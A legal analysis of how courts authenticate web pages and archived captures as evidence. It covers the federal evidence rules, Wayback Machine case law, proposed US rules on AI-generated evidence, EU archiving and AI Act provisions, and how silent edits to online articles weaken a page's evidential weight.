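According to Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017), the rule requires a party offering a web page as evidence to show what was on the site, that the exhibit reproduces it accurately, and that the content is attributable to the site's owner. A witness can usually do this by testifying that they opened the address at a stated time and that the exhibit matches what they saw. If the dispute is about what the page shows today, the judge can look at the page. For the swimming pool article, the resident could testify that her printout matches the page she read in March,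 but a council officer who first opened the page in July could testify only about what it showed from then on.

The mere possibility that someone altered a file doesn't make it inadmissible. Grimm and colleagues point out that if it did, no digital evidence would be admissible.

Online newspapers and government websites are easier still because they are self-authenticating, which means that the party needs no witness to show where the page came from. But a newspaper's page still looks like the newspaper's page after an agent has altered it. Courts also often take judicial notice of government pages, accepting a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably question the source. *Trump Admin's Agency Records Purge Tests Judicial Notice* (Gryskiewicz, 2026) connects recent changes to federal websites with this practice. Freilich and Kesselheim found silent changes in 114 federal datasets,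 which is a good reason for judges to ask which version they are looking at.

Authenticating a page also doesn't prove that its content is true. If the resident offers the article to prove what the pool cost, the council can object that it is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. That objection doesn't apply if she offers the article only to prove what the newspaper published.

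### Certificates in place of witnesses

Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace live testimony about many electronic records. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system "that produces an accurate result" (quoted in *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*). Website contents can qualify, according to Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The certificate normally shows that the copy has the same hash as the original, according to JD Supra.

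A matching hash proves that the copy is identical to the original. If someone copies the newspaper's database in July, the certificate will be accurate, but it will cover the altered article.

Rule 902(13) could help more, because the certificate describes how the system works. In *United States v. Kilpatrick*, a 2012 case that Grimm and colleagues discuss, a defendant claimed that someone had altered text messages sent by pager. A records custodian testified that the company's server saved each message automatically and that nobody could edit the saved messages, and the court accepted them. A newspaper could truthfully say the same about a store of published versions that neither its staff nor its agent can change, but not about a live website that an agent can edit.

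A certificate also can't cover facts that the system doesn't record. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), Facebook certified that its automated systems had kept a set of chat messages. The court held that this showed only that one account had sent messages to another at certain times, and that prosecutors needed other evidence of who had written them. Similarly, if an editor and their agent share an account, the account name in an audit trail doesn't show which of them made an edit.

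### Disagreement over the Wayback Machine

In the click-fraud case *US v. Gasperini* (2018), prosecutors used Wayback Machine captures of websites registered to the defendant. The Internet Archive's office manager explained how the archive collects and stores pages, then compared the prosecution's screenshots with the archive's own copies. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the decision to admit the captures. The defendant cited *Novak v. Tucows*, in which the same court had approved the exclusion of captures, but the party offering them in that case had called nobody to explain where they came from.

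A trial court in Kansas went further in *Marten Transport LTD v Plattform Advertising Inc* (2016). It found an archive employee's testimony sufficient, then held that none was needed because it had to take judicial notice of what the captures showed. TheTMCA's *Federal Court Travels “Wayback” and Takes Judicial Notice of Internet Archive* quotes the court's observation that nobody had suggested the archive ever added anything to a page except its toolbar and some code for links. The following year, Lerner and colleagues described ways for outsiders to change what some captures displayed.

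The appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi rejected judicial notice in a 2022 case about an online auction of a large housing module. The winning bidder offered $177,500 and then refused to pay, relying on a term that limited damages to 20% of the bid. To prove the term, the bidder offered a printout and a Wayback Machine capture. The auction company's office manager had found the printed terms on another company's website, which she did not know well, and no witness vouched for the capture. The trial judge accepted both and awarded $35,500.

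The appeals court reversed in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring, Incorporated* (2022). Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote that judicial notice requires a source whose accuracy can't reasonably be doubted, and that a private internet archive doesn't meet that standard. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. In *Newell v. Inland Publications Inc* (2024), a federal court in Washington state took judicial notice that an archived page existed, which is narrower than accepting everything on it.

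These courts generally admit captures when someone who knows the archive vouches for them, but they disagree about whether a judge may admit captures without that support. The Internet Archive tells users how to request an affidavit, so a party can avoid the dispute by getting one. An archive with an anonymous operator, such as archive.today, would have difficulty supplying a credible witness. Neither appeal was decided on evidence that anyone had altered a capture, so they give little guidance on how a court would treat such evidence.

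Publishers sometimes need these captures themselves. In *White v. PayPal*, PayPal wanted to enforce an arbitration clause in the 2015 terms of its shopping tool Honey, but apparently had no copy of them. It pointed to the Wayback Machine without submitting a screenshot, and the court refused to order arbitration under those terms, according to *If You Don’t Keep Good Records, Don’t Be Surprised* on Eric Goldman's blog.

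### Proposed rules on AI evidence

Neither of the two proposed federal rules on AI evidence is in force. Proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. That includes a detector's conclusion that AI had rewritten a paragraph, but probably not a server's log entry showing that an agent changed a figure at 14:02, because the entry contains no opinion.

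The public could comment on proposed Rule 707 from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. In May 2026, the responsible committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily to require an expert, but decided not to publish it for further comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can audit its output.

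Draft Rule 901(c), which deals with fabricated evidence, has not reached the comment stage. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that a party claiming that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool the witness too. The rule would also cover self-authenticating items, and the draft note specifically mentions newspapers.

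Under this draft, an agent's silent rewrite of an old article might count as partial fabrication, but the same edit made by hand would not. Readers usually can't tell whether an agent or a person made the edit without the publisher's log, so the stricter standard could depend on a fact only the publisher knows. The committee is considering whether the rule should cover all AI, but that wouldn't solve this problem.

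The committee has kept the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the issue. In a survey of federal judges in January 2026, 15 of the 931 who responded said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant. Nobody has established whether AI produced the material.

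The committee heard from technical experts on 15 October. Afterwards, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### The EU's presumption for qualified archives

The EU's eIDAS regulation governs electronic identification and trust services, such as electronic signatures. A 2024 revision, Regulation 2024/1183, added electronic archiving. Under its Article 45i, documents kept by a qualified electronic archiving service get a presumption of integrity and origin for as long as the provider preserves them. Providers qualify through an independent audit and approval by a national supervisory body. Documents from other archives don't get this presumption, but courts may not reject them solely because the service was not qualified.

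A qualified service must protect documents against loss and alteration, except for changes to their storage medium or format. InterPARES allows similar changes. The service must also be able to issue an automated report, signed or sealed by the service, confirming that the presumption covers a retrieved document. Anyone who disputes the document must then produce evidence against it.

The presumption begins when the archive receives the document. It therefore covers the March wording of the pool article if the newspaper deposits each article on the day of publication, but the altered wording if the newspaper deposits its whole website in July. In both cases it covers the deposited file, which could differ from what readers saw.

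Unlike the archivists' presumption of authenticity, the eIDAS presumption applies without evidence of how the record creator kept a document before handing it over. A court that wants to know how a newspaper kept an article in the months before deposit will therefore have to ask the newspaper. National archives and libraries don't automatically count as trust service providers. A dated copy in a national library could still be excellent evidence, but the library would have to explain how it kept the copy.

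### Whether the AI Act requires agents to keep logs

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Editing news articles or library catalogues is not a listed use, so the Act does not generally require logs from agents that edit published records.

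Some agents that edit records could still fall under the Act because of their purpose. The list includes systems that help judges research facts and law or help police assess the reliability of evidence. An agent that rewrites case summaries as part of such a system might be covered, although the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks.

Even then, the logs might not help someone reconstruct an edit. Article 12 calls for automatically recording events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't specifically require saving the text before and after a change. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, while a dispute over an article may arise decades later.

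Article 50 imposes a separate duty that is more relevant to silent edits. It requires organisations to disclose that AI has generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so organisations usually wouldn't have to tell readers about an AI edit that an editor had approved.

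### How silent editing changes a page's weight

A court can admit a web page and still give it little weight. One way to express weight is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations:

Likelihood ratio = probability that the page shows the sentence if the newspaper published it ÷ probability that the page shows it if the newspaper did not

The figures in this example are invented for this report, since nobody has measured the real rates. Suppose the council claims that the March article gave the cost of the pool as £3.8 million, and relies on the live page in July as proof. If the article did give that figure, the page would still show it 98% of the time. If it didn't, the page would show it only 0.1% of the time, because someone would have had to change it. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.001, or 980.

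Now suppose agents often edit old articles without a note, which raises the second figure to 2%. The ratio falls to 0.98 ÷ 0.02, or 49, so the page has only a twentieth of its former strength as evidence, even though it looks the same.

How much this matters depends on the other evidence. A judge who thought the council's claim was as likely to be true as false would end up 99.9% sure with a likelihood ratio of 980 and 98% sure with a ratio of 49. If the resident's testimony had instead left the claim with only a 1% chance of being true, the odds would be 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio would give the new odds. The table starts from that 1% and adds possible second copies that also show £3.8 million.

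| Evidence for £3.8 million | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Live page, silent edits rare | 980 | 91% |
| Live page, silent edits common | 49 | 33% |
| The same page and an independent capture from March | 2,401 | 96% |
| The same page and a partner site that copies half of all silent edits | 96 | 49% |
| The same page and an app that uses the same database | 49 | 33% |

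If the independent capture is assumed to be wrong as often as the live page, its ratio is also 49. The two ratios can be multiplied only if an error in one copy does not make an error in the other more likely. An archive that stored the page in March under its own control nearly meets this condition, so the capture adds more evidential weight than was lost.

The app's copy adds no evidence because the app takes its text from the newspaper's database, so any edit to the database appears in both places. Ten more copies from the same source would still leave the ratio at 49. The partner site's copy only about doubles the ratio, because when the newspaper's page shows a figure the newspaper never published, the partner site shows the same figure half the time.

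An archive's independence also depends on when it captured the page. A web archive that first captured the page in July would have stored the altered text, however reliable the archive is. In this case, a March capture would show £4.2 million. With the same error rates, it would exactly cancel the support from the live page and return the probability of the council's claim to 1%. A tamper-evident log with an outside witness could also restore the page's weight as evidence, by making it less likely that someone had changed the article without leaving a trace.

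An average rate of alteration could still mislead a court, because people have more reason to change pages that are in dispute, as archive.today's operator did. The rate for a contested article may therefore be well above 2%. This difference would rarely affect admissibility under Rule 901, since a reasonable juror could still believe the page at a ratio far below 49. Silent editing therefore weakens a page as evidence long before it makes the page inadmissible.

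### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing genuine material as fake. Such denials become more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes. In the calculation, the liar wants a jury to treat a ratio of 49 as if it were 1.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, a set of survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a politician's scandal or watched a video of it, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. These claims won back some support among those who had read about the scandal, but had little effect on those who had watched the video. The results suggest that written records are easier to dismiss than video. But the experiments measured support for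 politicians, not jurors' verdicts, and they predate today's more convincing synthetic video.

In the survey, 15 judges reported deepfake challenges, but that figure doesn't separate honest doubts from false ones, so it doesn't show how often people benefit from falsely calling real evidence fake. Furman cites a 2019 case in which an appeals court approved excluding a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. The defendant had not connected it to any message in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a verdict because a defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

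The Canadian Judicial Council similarly advises judges not to accept a claim that evidence was fabricated just because the technology to do so exists, but not to dismiss the claim either, according to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026). In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

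Many lawyers see nothing fundamentally new in electronic evidence. Grimm and colleagues quote a Pennsylvania court that compared faked e-mails with forged signatures, stolen letterhead and letters typed on someone else's typewriter. Courts have long dealt with possible forgeries by hearing witnesses and comparing the document with other evidence, without assuming that it is genuine or that all documents are suspect.

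This reply's weak point is its reliance on human judgement. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier question whether judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Brinsa reports that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told the committee at the October meeting that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in future. That leaves corroboration, such as the original file, an unbroken chain of custody or a second source.

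A party can often corroborate an e-mail or a text message, because the sender and the recipient each have a copy. A local news article from 1987 is harder to corroborate. Thousands of people may have read it, but few would have kept it, and a witness who remembers the story is unlikely to remember whether a figure was 4.2 or 3.8. A lawyer could then reasonably challenge the live page, and a newspaper without an early copy or a trustworthy log would have no good answer.
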